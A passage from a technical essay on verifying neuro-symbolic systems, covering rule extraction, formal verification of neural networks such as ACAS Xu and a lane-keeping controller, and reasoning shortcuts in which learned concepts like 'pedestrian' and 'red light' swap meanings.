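Darrah and colleagues considered describing the exact shape of each cell, but warned that the result might be no easier to understand than the network's weights. A later geometric algorithm for the same type of network produced rules that agreed completely with the trained network but were hard for people to read. A team could use exact rules for automated checks and approximate ones for discussion with pilots and engineers. Both sets would describe the network only as it was when they were extracted, so its next adaptation could make them out of date.

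Taylor and Darrah (2005), in *Rule extraction as a formal method*, argue that extraction is a formal method, meaning a technique that uses logic and discrete mathematics to specify and examine software. The term fairly describes the notation, but a precisely stated rule can still be wrong about the network, as the iris rules were in nearly one case in five.

### Explaining a network or replacing it

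The importance of a disagreement between the network and the extracted rules depends on which will control the system. Suppose the pump network has learned to stop an overheated pump only if it is also vibrating, but the extracted rule correctly omits the vibration condition. This error in extraction is dangerous if the network stays in service, because analysts will approve a rule that the network does not follow, but it removes the network's fault if the rules replace the network.

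Fidelity can therefore be a misleading target when the extracted model will replace the network. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) derived simple models from networks that play video games. In Ms. Pac-Man, one simple model had a fidelity of 82.9% but played poorly. In Road Runner, a decision tree chose the same action as its network only 54.7% of the time but scored slightly better than the network.

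Towell and Shavlik also found that, on new examples from the splice-junction task, their extracted rules were more accurate than the networks they came from. The researchers think the networks had fitted accidental features of the training data, and that extraction removed many of the small weights responsible. On the promoter task, the rules had a similar advantage until the researchers improved the training to reduce this overfitting.

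Replacing a network with rules can also save computing resources. *Bern2Edge* (2026) converts networks into rules for small devices. On census data often used to predict income, it produced 24 to 46 rules that were 82.9% to 84.2% accurate. The rules needed 30 of a chip's arithmetic blocks whatever the size of the original network, while a version of the network based on lookup tables needed up to 301. The paper describes the loss of accuracy as modest. However, for tasks such as recognising pedestrians, it will often be impossible to produce a readable replacement.

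Rules that replace a network need their own checks. Wurm distinguishes consistent rules, which do not contradict each other, from exhaustive ones, which determine an output for every input. A decision tree has both properties because every input follows exactly one path. A list of separate rules may have neither. For example, it could contain a conflict like the one over the reactor's cooling pump and have no rule for a pump whose thermometer has failed. Developers also have to test how the rules perform in the complete system, as they would for any other controller.

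If the network stays in service, it can be worth proving that a single important rule holds for all inputs. Wurm shows that checking whether a rule holds is co-NP-complete for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for a negative sum and pass a positive one on unchanged. Confirming that a given input breaks the rule is quick, but no known algorithm can quickly establish in every case that no such input exists, and the time required may grow exponentially with the network's size. The result also applies to M-of-N rules, so even a rule that fits in one line can be very hard to check. This is a worst-case result, and some practical networks are much easier to check.

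Another option is to design the network so that its units already correspond to logical formulas. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) uses a logic in which statements can have any truth value from 0 to 1, and the value of "A AND B" is A + B − 1, or 0 if the result is negative. A unit with two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1 calculates the same value if its output cannot go below 0 or above 1. For example, if A is 0.7 and B is 0.8, both the formula and the unit give 0.5. Values do not need to be rounded to true or false, so the problem with intermediate values in the bearing unit does not arise.

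Rules extracted after training often fail to match networks with intermediate values exactly. The paper's claim that extraction leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap" is too general, though, because the M-of-N rule for the bearing unit was exact when its inputs were 0 or 1. In the alternative approach, the formula matches the network exactly only if every unit meets certain mathematical requirements. Otherwise, it is an approximation whose error developers can measure.

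Experts often want to correct the extracted rules, and doing so deliberately lowers the rules' fidelity to the network. If they delete the vibration condition from the pump's shutdown rule, the rules will disagree with the network whenever a pump overheats without vibrating. Inserting the corrected rule or retraining changes the network, so developers have to extract the rules again and repeat the fidelity tests before using the new rules to explain it.

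## Verifying the network and the symbolic program together

Tests and extracted rules do not establish what a network does on untested inputs. Formal verification can prove that a stated property holds for every input in a region, even if the region contains infinitely many inputs. In a hybrid system, such a proof covers only the network, so developers also have to prove that the symbolic program is safe whenever the network has the property.

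### Proving a property of a network

The basic question has this form:

for every input *x* in the region *X*, the output *f*(*x*) satisfies the property *P*

For the pump, the region might contain all inputs with a temperature above 95 °C and test mode off, and the property might be that the shutdown output exceeds 0.5. A verifier is a program that looks for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the property. It finds one, proves none exists, or runs out of time.

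A network with two inputs and two ReLU units shows how this works:

- *h*₁ = relu(*x*₁ − *x*₂)
- *h*₂ = relu(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5)
- *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

Suppose *x*₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *x*₂ between 0 and 0.2, and developers want to prove that *y* is always above 0. Bound propagation carries these ranges through the network layer by layer:

1. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and so does *h*₁.
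2. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5 lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 0.3.
3. The output *y* is therefore at least 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.

This does not prove the property, although the property is true. The real minimum of *y* is 0.1. The calculated minimum is too low because it combines the smallest *h*₁, which requires *x*₁ = 0.4, with the largest *h*₂, which requires *x*₁ = 0.6.

The verifier can complete the proof by splitting the region. If it cuts the range of *x*₁ into four slices of width 0.05 and repeats the calculation for each, the lower bound on *y* is at least 0.05 in every slice. Two slices would not be enough, because the bound in each would be exactly 0. Splitting works well when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 pieces, but doing the same for the 3,072 values of a small colour image would give more than 10⁹²⁴.

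A verifier can also calculate tighter bounds by keeping them as formulas in the inputs. Here *h*₁ always equals *x*₁ − *x*₂, because that difference is never negative. For *h*₂, the verifier uses a straight line that never falls below the unit's output in this range, 0.75(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.4). Subtracting the two gives

*y* ≥ 0.25*x*₁ − 1.75*x*₂ + 0.3

The right side is at least 0.05 throughout the region, so the property follows without any splitting.

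Constraint solving instead considers the units case by case. If the second unit is off, *y* equals *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at least 0.2. If it is on, *y* equals 0.5 − 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.1. The answer is exact because the network is linear within each case. However, *n* units that could be on or off produce up to 2^*n* cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Solvers such as Reluplex avoid examining most of these cases, but Wurm's worst-case result still applies to these solvers.

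The best current tools combine the two methods in an approach called branch and bound. They propagate bounds first. Where the bounds are too loose, they split the problem into two cases, one with an undecided unit on and one with it off, and calculate new bounds for each.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares verifiers on the same problems and equally priced hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports the results of seven tools. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 instances in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. The runner-up, NeuralSAT, solved 2,437.

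The networks in the competition varied greatly in size:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for drones (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Is the advice suitable throughout a region? |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Does the label survive a change of up to 1/255 in each pixel value? |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Does the label survive small changes to the pixels? |
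| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | Does the generated image show a vehicle at the requested distance? |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to about 150,000 | Does the label survive changes to one or more pixels? |

Teams proposed these networks as problems, and a tool could fail on some or all of the instances for any of them. Parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty. A generator with five varying inputs can be easier to verify than a much smaller classifier whose input pixels can all change. The two vision transformers are deliberately shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and they classify only about 60% of images correctly.

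The regions can also be very small. One verification problem is to check whether an indoor robot still recognises an object when its camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof for such a region is valid but covers far less movement than the camera makes in normal use. Developers can get proofs for larger regions by verifying a decision tree extracted from the network, but these proofs do not necessarily hold for the network itself.

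Verifiers can also give wrong answers. Under the stricter of two scoring rules, three of the seven tools gave 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which relies on sampling and is not presented as fully reliable, gave 55 of them. The organisers included problems with hidden counterexamples to expose errors, so any tool that reports a proof for one of these problems probably has a bug. A developer who uses a proof in a safety case should therefore run a second verifier or, better, have the first one produce a proof that a simpler program can check. Kaulen and colleagues list such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

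### From the network to the whole system

A system may be unsafe even if each of its outputs has the required property. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) point out that most research on the ACAS Xu networks has examined one output at a time. But whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of outputs and on how the aircraft move between them. When Bak and Tran analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion, they found encounters that ended in a collision.

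Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) propose a general way to connect the two levels in *Vehicle*. Let *s* be the symbolic program and *f* the network. A function *e* converts real-world quantities into network inputs, and *u* converts the outputs back. Developers then prove three statements:

1. Φ(*h*) ⇒ Ψ(*s*(*h*)) for every component *h*. If a component has the property Φ, the program that uses it has the safety property Ψ.
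2. Ξ(*g*) ⇒ Φ(*u* ∘ *g* ∘ *e*) for every network *g*. If a network has the property Ξ, the network and its conversions together have Φ.
3. Ξ(*f*). The trained network has Ξ.

Together, the statements imply that the complete system is safe. The first statement doesn't mention the network, so people can prove it with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. Proof assistants are unsuitable for the third statement. The largest networks that anyone has verified entirely inside one have a few hundred neurons, according to Daggitt and colleagues, while specialised verifiers have handled networks with up to millions of neurons.

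The example is a car on a straight road six metres wide, in a changing cross-wind. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of up to 0.25 metres. At each time step, a network receives the current reading *x* and the previous reading *y*, and returns a change *c* in the car's sideways velocity. The car should never leave the road as long as the wind speed changes by no more than 1 per step.

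For this, the network needs the following property whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre:

|*c* + 2*x* − *y*| < 1.25

For example, if the car is 1 metre to one side of the centre and was previously 0.5 metres to that side, *c* must lie between −2.75 and −0.25, which pushes the car back towards the centre.

The equations of motion show why this is enough. Let *d* stand for *c* + 2*x* − *y*. When we substitute the network's output into the equations, the car's position and velocity cancel out, which leaves

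next position = (previous sensor error) − 2 × (current sensor error) + *d* + (change in wind)

The four terms can contribute at most 0.25, 0.5, just under 1.25, and 1, so the car stays less than 3 metres from the centre. The next reading is then within 3.25 metres, and the same argument applies to the next step. The car therefore never leaves the road if it starts from a suitable position. Daggitt and colleagues proved this in the proof assistant Agda.

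The theorem holds for any controller with the required property. If developers retrain the network, as SLANN does in static learning, they only have to prove the property again for the new network. If they replace the sensor with one whose error can reach 0.3 metres, they have to revise the theorem. They will probably also need a stricter property for the network, because the four terms already add up to the full 3 metres.

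### The embedding gap

The car's program works in metres, but its network expects inputs between 0 and 1. The conversion is *e*(*x*) = (*x* + 4)/8, so 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. If *a* and *b* are the converted readings, the network's property becomes

2.75 < *c* + 16*a* − 8*b* < 5.25, for *a* and *b* between 0.09375 and 0.90625

A road safety expert could check the version in metres but would have trouble recognising this one. An image network can have tens of thousands of inputs, too many for anyone to write or review such a property by hand. Proof assistants and network verifiers are both badly suited to connecting the two versions. Daggitt and colleagues call this lack of a practical method the embedding gap.

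Without such a method, developers usually write the same requirement three times, for the training software, the verifier and the proof assistant, and trust that the versions match. Even a small mismatch can mean that a correct proof about the network no longer applies to the whole system. Suppose the deployed program converts readings with (*x* + 5)/10. A car 3.25 metres from the centre then produces an input of 0.825, which the network treats as 2.6 metres, so the car may steer back too weakly.

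With the Vehicle tool, developers write the property once, in metres, along with the conversion. Its compiler then produces three things:

- a penalty for training, similar to the ones developers use to put rules into a network
- queries for Marabou, a network verifier
- a statement that Agda can use in the theorem about the car

If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres. Vehicle also stores a hash of the network file with the verification result, and Agda rejects the proof if the file has changed. This prevents a team that retrains the network repeatedly from applying an old proof to a new version.

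Vehicle can only verify what Marabou can. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so developers cannot directly state a property about braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed. The Agda proof also relies on Vehicle's report that the verification succeeded. Daggitt and colleagues have proved that the translations for training and for Marabou preserve the meaning of the property, but they have not proved this for the Agda translation. They describe the car as a toy example, since a real controller would also have to avoid obstacles and follow a route.

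### Networks that feed a probabilistic reasoner

Some hybrids pass the network's probabilities to a symbolic program that calculates with them. To verify the final answer, developers can bound the network's outputs over a region of inputs and then propagate those bounds through the program's formula.

This is easy for the program that adds two handwritten digits. Suppose a verifier proves that, for all small changes to two images, the network gives the first a probability of at least 0.90 of being a 3 and the second at least 0.92 of being a 4. The program then gives a sum of 7 a probability of at least 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.828. Other pairs of digits that add up to 7 can only increase this probability.

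The calculation is harder if a probability appears more than once in the formula. In an earlier example, an exact layer at the end of the pump network excluded the combination of an overheated pump, no test mode and no shutdown. If *o*, *t* and *s* are the network's probabilities for overheating, test mode and shutdown, the layer gives a shutdown the probability

*s* / (1 − *o*(1 − *t*)(1 − *s*))

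Suppose the pump stops when this exceeds 0.5, and a verifier has shown that *o* stays between 0.85 and 0.95, *t* between 0.05 and 0.15, and *s* between 0.25 and 0.35. If we bound the top and bottom of the fraction separately, the lower bound is 0.25/0.53 = 0.47, so the proof fails. But *s* appears in both places and cannot be 0.25 in one and 0.35 in the other. The true minimum over these ranges is 0.55, so the pump always stops. This is the same problem as with *x*₁ in the small network, and it can be solved in the same ways, by splitting the ranges or tracking how the quantities depend on each other.

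A program with thousands of such operations loses some precision at many of them. Bounding the network's outputs one at a time also ignores relations between them. If the network never produces the worst values of *o*, *t* and *s* for the same image, the system is safer than the bound implies. The proof also assumes that the output labelled "overheated" tracks heat.

### A network backed by a reference table

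ACAS Xu gives a drone one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Its horizontal logic consists of five tables, one for each possible previous advisory. Each table covers about 90 million situations and is 944 MB. Current flight computers have only a few hundred megabytes of memory, so researchers trained networks of about 0.5 MB each to reproduce the tables.

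The networks are least reliable when a turn is required, which is when their advice matters most. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five networks with the lookup tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of situations clear of conflict, but in only 57% to 70% of those that required a turn.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) designed a hybrid to address this in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. It uses the network only where a proof shows that it is consistent with the table:

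1. Developers divide the possible situations into boxes whose corners are neighbouring table entries.
2. For each box, a verifier checks whether every advisory the network can give inside it also appears at one of the corners.
3. If the proof fails, developers store that part of the table in a "safety net".
4. In flight, a program checks whether the current situation lies in a stored box. If so, it uses the table, and otherwise it uses the network.

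In 87% of the boxes, all corners have the same advisory, so the network must match it. The check is more lenient where the corners differ. If the advisory is a weak left turn at some corners and a strong left turn at others, the network may give either one anywhere in the box.

Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds of both aircraft and considered only horizontal conflicts at a single time setting, which left 304,000 boxes. They first ran DeepPoly, a bound propagation tool, which took about 15 minutes. Reluplex and another exact solver then took 48 to 63 hours on the boxes DeepPoly could not decide.

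*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026), which reviews this work, gives the sizes of the two best designs. One had 122 MB of networks and a 162 kB safety net, and the other had 218 MB of networks and a 39 kB safety net. If each box takes 24 bytes, enough for two corners with three coordinates each, the safety nets held about 6,750 and 1,600 boxes. The proof would then have succeeded for about 98% and 99.5% of all boxes.

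The smaller design needs about 97% less memory than the original tables, which take up roughly 4 GB. But its safety net covers only one pair of speeds. Covering all speeds and time settings would require about 37 billion boxes, 121,000 times as many. Boniol and colleagues cite at least 65 MB per table for networks with a safety net, even with one input fixed.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified, open-source systems related to ACAS X, one for horizontal and one for vertical manoeuvres. They compared the networks with the tables at every grid point and stored each point where the two disagreed. The last row of the table below is a calculation for comparison. A MiB is slightly more than a megabyte.

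| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |
| Plain list of advisories, one byte per point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The paper compares the totals with the 4 GiB that the full ACAS X needs and reports large savings, but the simplified systems cover far fewer situations than the full one. A plain list of the correct advisories would be just as accurate as either hybrid and take less memory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that better encoding could shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, and they warn that their sizes do not carry over to a full ACAS X. The experiment shows that the method gives correct results at every grid point,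 but not yet that it saves memory.

Its guarantee is also narrower than the one from Damour and colleagues, whose proofs cover all situations inside a box. The newer system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables interpolate between points. With 41 values for a full circle, neighbouring angles are on average 9° apart, and the newer system ignores smaller differences.

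The approach fits EASA's W-shaped process unusually well because the table is a complete specification. Christensen and colleagues train and test on the same data, which would normally be a serious mistake, but here the data contain every case the system will distinguish. Even a poor network would pass, since each error only adds an entry to the safety net. The method is therefore attractive for compressing a function that engineers already have, but it does not help with tasks such as recognising pedestrians, for which no correct table exists.

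Where a table exists, developers may not need a network. Boniol and colleagues converted the ACAS Xu tables into binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no questions that store identical branches only once. Each diagram takes 1.8 to 2.8 MB and gives the same advisory as the table in all 90 million situations. On four small onboard computers, the diagrams answered 25 to 70 times faster on average than the networks. Their main drawback is that they omit the scores behind each advisory, which ACAS Xu needs when several aircraft are nearby. For encounters with a single aircraft, the diagrams look like the better choice because they are exact and smaller than the hybrid.

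### What a proof leaves out

A verifier needs a mathematical statement of the property to be proved, but nobody can write down the property that matters for tasks such as recognising pedestrians. Researchers usually prove robustness instead, meaning that the network gives the same answer for every image sufficiently close to a given one. This rules out some errors, but if the network misses a pedestrian in the original image, a robustness proof shows only that it also misses the pedestrian in all the similar images. Daggitt and colleagues accept that, for this reason, Vehicle does not easily apply to vision or language.

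Rounding is another gap, because Vehicle's proofs assume exact real numbers, while computers store a limited number of digits. In VNN-COMP 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but not on another. When they checked counterexamples with a tolerance of one millionth, the number of wrong or unsupported answers rose from 62 to 495. SobolBox accounted for most of these, but the other tools' count also rose, from 7 to 58.

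Developers can protect a proof against rounding by leaving a margin. The theorem about the car requires |*c* + 2*x* − *y*| to be below 1.25. If developers prove that it is below 1.2 in exact arithmetic, rounding can change the network's output by up to 0.05 and the car will still stay on the road. They still have to show that the rounding error on the car's hardware stays within that margin. They should also verify the converted model from the second V of EASA's process, as well as the trained one.

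A proof can also be correct about the wrong requirement. The Reluplex paper lists ten properties for ACAS Xu, each checked on some of its networks. Boniol and colleagues later checked the same properties on their exact diagrams and found that four of the ten fail for at least one of the five reference tables. The first two each fail for three tables. Some of these failures may not indicate a problem, because the Reluplex researchers checked several of the properties on only one network and may not have meant them to apply to every table. But if a property is meant to hold everywhere and a table violates it, any network that satisfies the property must differ from that table. Engineers then have to decide whether the property or the table describes safe flight, which a verifier cannot determine.

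## Checking that learned symbols mean what the rules assume

A proof about a symbolic program treats "pedestrian" as the name of one of the network's outputs. Developers need to validate that this output tracks real pedestrians. Checking the system's decisions is often not enough, because the system can make the right decision every time even when the network's outputs have the wrong meanings.

### How two symbols can change places

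In the first section's example, a network outputs the symbols "red light" and "pedestrian", and a program stops the car for either one and otherwise lets it go. Suppose that, to save work, developers label each training image only with the correct action. A network that swaps the two symbols still produces the correct action for every image, so training does not correct the swap.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) considers what happens if developers reuse this network in an ambulance. The new rule lets the ambulance pass a red light in an emergency but still requires it to stop for pedestrians.

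| On the road | Network reports | Action in ordinary driving | Correct action in an emergency | Ambulance's action in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light | Pedestrian | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Stop | **Go** |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The ambulance drives at the pedestrian even though the program applies the new rule correctly.

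A formal proof would not have prevented this. The program has three inputs (red light, pedestrian and emergency), so a verifier can check all eight combinations and confirm that it always stops when "pedestrian" is true. That proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the network sets "pedestrian" correctly. The network's perfect record in ordinary driving doesn't show this either, because the rule never required it to tell pedestrians from red lights there. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) lists formal verification, debugging and manual correction among the uses that depend on correct symbols.

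The example also weakens one of the main arguments for hybrids, that engineers can change a rule without retraining the network, because editing the rule made a harmless swap dangerous.

### Defining and counting reasoning shortcuts

Researchers call this kind of error a reasoning shortcut, and they call the symbols a network supplies to the rules *concepts*. Let *g* be the true values of the concepts in a situation, *α*(*g*) the values the network reports, and *β* the program that turns values into an action. The network has a reasoning shortcut if

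*β*(*α*(*g*)) = *β*(*g*) for every *g* in the training data, but *α*(*g*) ≠ *g* for at least one possible *g*

In the driving example, one combination of concepts leads to "go" and three lead to "stop". The network can output any of the three "stop" combinations for each true one, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings that fit the labels. One is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts. All 26 remain even if the training data contain every combination, so more images of the same kind would not help.

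*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) shows that shortcuts often come from a symmetry in the rules. Suppose a network reads a rotary valve with four settings, and the labels give only the number of steps the valve turned between two pictures. If the network reads every setting one step too far, it still gets every label right. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) finds that shortcuts affect both exact reasoning layers and softened versions of the rules, so the choice between them makes little difference.

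Developers can look for shortcuts before training. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents countrss, which turns the definition into a logical formula and counts its solutions. For a rule that is true when three bits are all 1, it finds six mappings that fit complete data (the correct one and the five other orders of the bits). For a rule that is true when an odd number of the bits are 1, it finds 24 with complete data and 192 with a single training example.

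The tool assumes that each image determines its concepts and that the rules give exactly one answer. It works for every task in the benchmark except the one with real driving scenes. The 2026 constraint analysis offers a simpler test, which checks whether the correct mapping is the only one possible.

### Task accuracy and concept accuracy

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues measured how often networks learn shortcuts in practice. They trained networks on every combination of concepts and collected 30 nearly perfect models for each of three methods. On the addition of two handwritten digits, 83% to 100% of the models had learned a shortcut. For example, a network that reads both digits at once can output them in the wrong order, because 3 + 1 and 1 + 3 have the same sum. On a task with three bits, every model had learned a shortcut, even though the networks received the bits directly rather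 than as images.

The table shows average F1 scores in percent from this study and the 2024 benchmark. The methods include DeepProbLog, which combines neural networks with a logic program, and Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic.

| Task | Method | Score for final answers | Score for concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit addition with 16 of 100 pairs | DeepProbLog | 85 | 0.1 |
| Digit addition with 16 of 100 pairs | Semantic loss | 99 | 0.2 |
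| Patterns of shapes | DeepProbLog | 87 | 25 |
| Real driving scenes | DeepProbLog | 71 | 39 |
| Rendered driving scenes | DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 |
| Rendered driving scenes | Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 |

In the addition task, each training pair had either two even digits or two odd ones. A network could therefore classify a 4 and an 8 as a 3 and a 9 and still get 12. The network trained with the semantic loss got almost all the sums right while misclassifying almost all the digits.

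In the driving tests, a low concept score can also come from images that are hard to interpret. Even when the researchers trained a network directly on concept labels for the real scenes, it scored only 60. The remaining gap of about 21 points is a better estimate of how much the missing labels lowered the score.

Bortolotti and colleagues also tested the ambulance rule on the rendered scenes. Action scores fell from 80 to 62 with DeepProbLog, from 82 to 72 with Logic Tensor Networks, and from 93 to 47 with an ordinary network without rules. But a network built on CLIP, a pretrained image model, fell only from 90 to 81, although its concept score of 43 was the lowest. The concept scores of the two purely neural systems are less reliable, because the researchers had to infer the concepts from the networks' internal activity. Still, an average concept score is a poor predictor of how well a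 system will handle a particular new rule.

### Labelling some of the concepts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts as well as the actions. In the 2023 experiments on real driving scenes, this raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39 to 61 and lowered its action score from 71 to 68. I think that is a good trade for a safety-critical system, because tests reveal the lost accuracy but not the shortcuts.

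The main drawback is the amount of human work. The dataset has 16,082 training images and 21 concepts, so labeling every image for every concept takes about 338,000 yes-or-no answers, or roughly 280 hours at three seconds each. The answers must also be correct. In many images, annotators had marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent, and the network learned to do the same.

A few labels can be enough to teach a network the intended concepts if training uses them well. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) gives each concept a prototype, the average of the network's internal representations of its labelled examples. The network classifies a new image by its distance from each prototype. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4 to 96 on a version of the addition task and from 25 to 94 on the patterns of shapes.

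The method assumes that images of the same concept form a cluster, which is more plausible for handwritten 7s than for obstacles. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report improvements on real driving scenes. However, the survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither prototypes nor ordinary concept labels prevent all shortcuts in driving scenes.

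Some remedies need no labels but catch only certain errors. For example, developers can have a second network reconstruct the image from the concepts. This penalises the first network if it classifies both 2s and 5s as 4s, because the second network cannot recover the original digit from a 4. It does not penalise a consistent swap, which loses no information. Developers who discover a consistent swap can easily repair it by exchanging the names of the two outputs, but renaming cannot separate concepts that the network has merged.

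### Training on several tasks

Developers can also train the network on a second task that uses the same concepts differently. Suppose they add emergency drives, labelled with the ambulance's correct action. A red light alone requires "stop" in ordinary driving but "go" in an emergency, so classifying it as a pedestrian would give the wrong action in an emergency. Only four of the 27 mappings fit both tasks. Three of those four are wrong because they confuse a pedestrian alone with a pedestrian at a red light. Training on both tasks does not rule them out, since each rule requires the same action in either situation.

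In an experiment by Marconato and colleagues, DeepProbLog's concept score was 0 when it learned to add pairs of digits, 38 when it learned to multiply them, and 99.8 when it learned both. Training on several tasks requires correct answers for each one. For the ambulance, that means recordings of emergencies with pedestrians in the road, which may have to come from simulation or a closed track.

Developers can easily misjudge which tasks are sufficient. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues discuss training on two pairs of digits, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, and conclude that learning both the sum and the product leaves only the correct reading. But a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 also gets both answers right, since the order of the digits affects neither. Adding a third task, whether the first digit is larger, would rule this out. Developers should therefore count the remaining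 mappings rather than rely on intuition.

### Separating the perception modules

If one module receives only the part of the image with the traffic light and another receives only the road, the network cannot label a pedestrian as a red light, because the module responsible for "red light" never receives the pedestrian. In the driving example, this eliminates all 26 shortcuts. In the 2023 experiments with complete data, it reduced the share of models with shortcuts to 0% for every method.

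Separation is less useful when the data are incomplete. The networks in the table above that got almost no digits right already read each digit separately. Separation is also hard to apply to real scenes, because the system has to find the traffic light first, and errors in that step affect everything after it. A single road module could still confuse pedestrians, cyclists and cars, because all of them appear on the road.

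### Estimating uncertainty about concepts

If developers cannot remove a shortcut, they can try to make the system uncertain about the concepts the shortcut affects. An ordinary network is usually confident even when it has confused two concepts. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) train several networks and reward them for disagreeing about concepts while still predicting the right answers. One network might classify both pedestrians and red lights as "pedestrian", and another might classify both as "red light". Averaging their outputs gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 50% each. The networks still agree about green lights because the labels determine what those are.

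The method improved the uncertainty estimates of three kinds of hybrid system on four datasets, including real driving scenes. It needs no concept labels, but developers must train an ensemble of networks, and five to ten were enough in practice. They can then ask people to label the most uncertain concepts first, which reduces the labelling effort.

The average must preserve the dependence between the symbols. In the example, each network gives a 100% probability that at least one of the two symbols is true, so the car should certainly stop. If the program treated the two 50% probabilities as independent, it would calculate a 25% chance that the road was clear.

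Developers also have to decide what the ambulance should do when the system is uncertain. They could make it stop in an emergency unless the probability of a pedestrian is below 1%. This would protect pedestrians, but it would defeat the purpose of the new rule. The ambulance would also stop at every red light, because the system still cannot tell red lights from pedestrians.

### Checking the rules themselves

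The rules can be wrong even when perception is perfect. Chiatti and colleagues note that formal specifications for safety-critical systems come from designers and domain experts.

A solver can search for contradictions like the one about the reactor's overheated cooling pump. In the 2024 benchmark's summary of the driving rules, a green light implies the car can go forward, an obstacle implies it must stop, and stopping excludes going forward. Taken literally, these rules leave no permitted action when there is an obstacle at a green light. The summary may omit an exception that resolves the conflict, so developers should check the rules the program executes.

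A gap is a situation for which the rules do not determine an action. In the survey by Marconato and colleagues, the ambulance rule permits the ambulance to proceed if there is an emergency and no pedestrian. On its own, this rule does not require the ambulance to stop if there is a pedestrian. Software can find such gaps by listing every combination of symbols, but this cannot reveal that a symbol is missing, such as one for a police officer directing traffic. Developers can look for missing symbols by going through the operational design domain, the declared set of conditions for the system, and checking which symbol and rule cover each item.

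Experts may also disagree. To find out, developers can give each expert the same list of situations and have them write down the correct action independently. Suppose two experts agree on seven of the eight combinations for the ambulance but disagree on the eighth, a red light with no pedestrian in an emergency. One answers "go", and the other wants the driver to slow down and look for crossing traffic. A majority vote among more experts would settle the answer but could hide the underlying problem that the rules have no symbol for crossing traffic and no action between "stop" and "go".

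### Generating tests from the rules

Once the rules are sound, developers can use them to generate tests. A common approach is to choose, for each condition, two situations that differ only in that condition and require different actions. For the ambulance, four situations are enough:

1. nothing on the road, no emergency (go)
2. a pedestrian, no emergency (stop)
3. a red light, no emergency (stop)
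4. a red light in an emergency (go)

Testers have to show images to the system to test what the symbols mean, because setting the symbols directly tests only the program. The network that swaps the two symbols fails the fourth test, because the ambulance stops. But a network that reports both pedestrians and red lights as "red light" passes all four, and it would still drive at a pedestrian in an emergency. Both networks fail at least one test if testers try all eight combinations.

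The 21 concepts in the real driving dataset can combine in about two million ways, too many to photograph. Developers can instead check the 210 pairs of concepts for dangerous confusions. For each pair, software can search the rules for a situation in which confusing the two would change "stop" to "go". Testers then need images of those situations. Images that contain both concepts are often unhelpful, because a network that has swapped the two gives the same output as a correct one.

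The operational design domain determines how to vary the images, for example by light and weather. Bortolotti and colleagues' generator for rendered scenes works similarly. It picks an action, chooses concepts that lead to that action under the rules, and renders a matching scene. This makes rare situations easy to produce, but a network that recognises rendered pedestrians may still miss real ones.

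Tests generated from the rules cannot show that a rule is wrong, because the same rule supplies the expected answer. Some tests therefore need expected answers from another source, such as accident reports or experts who have not seen the rules.

### When to run each check
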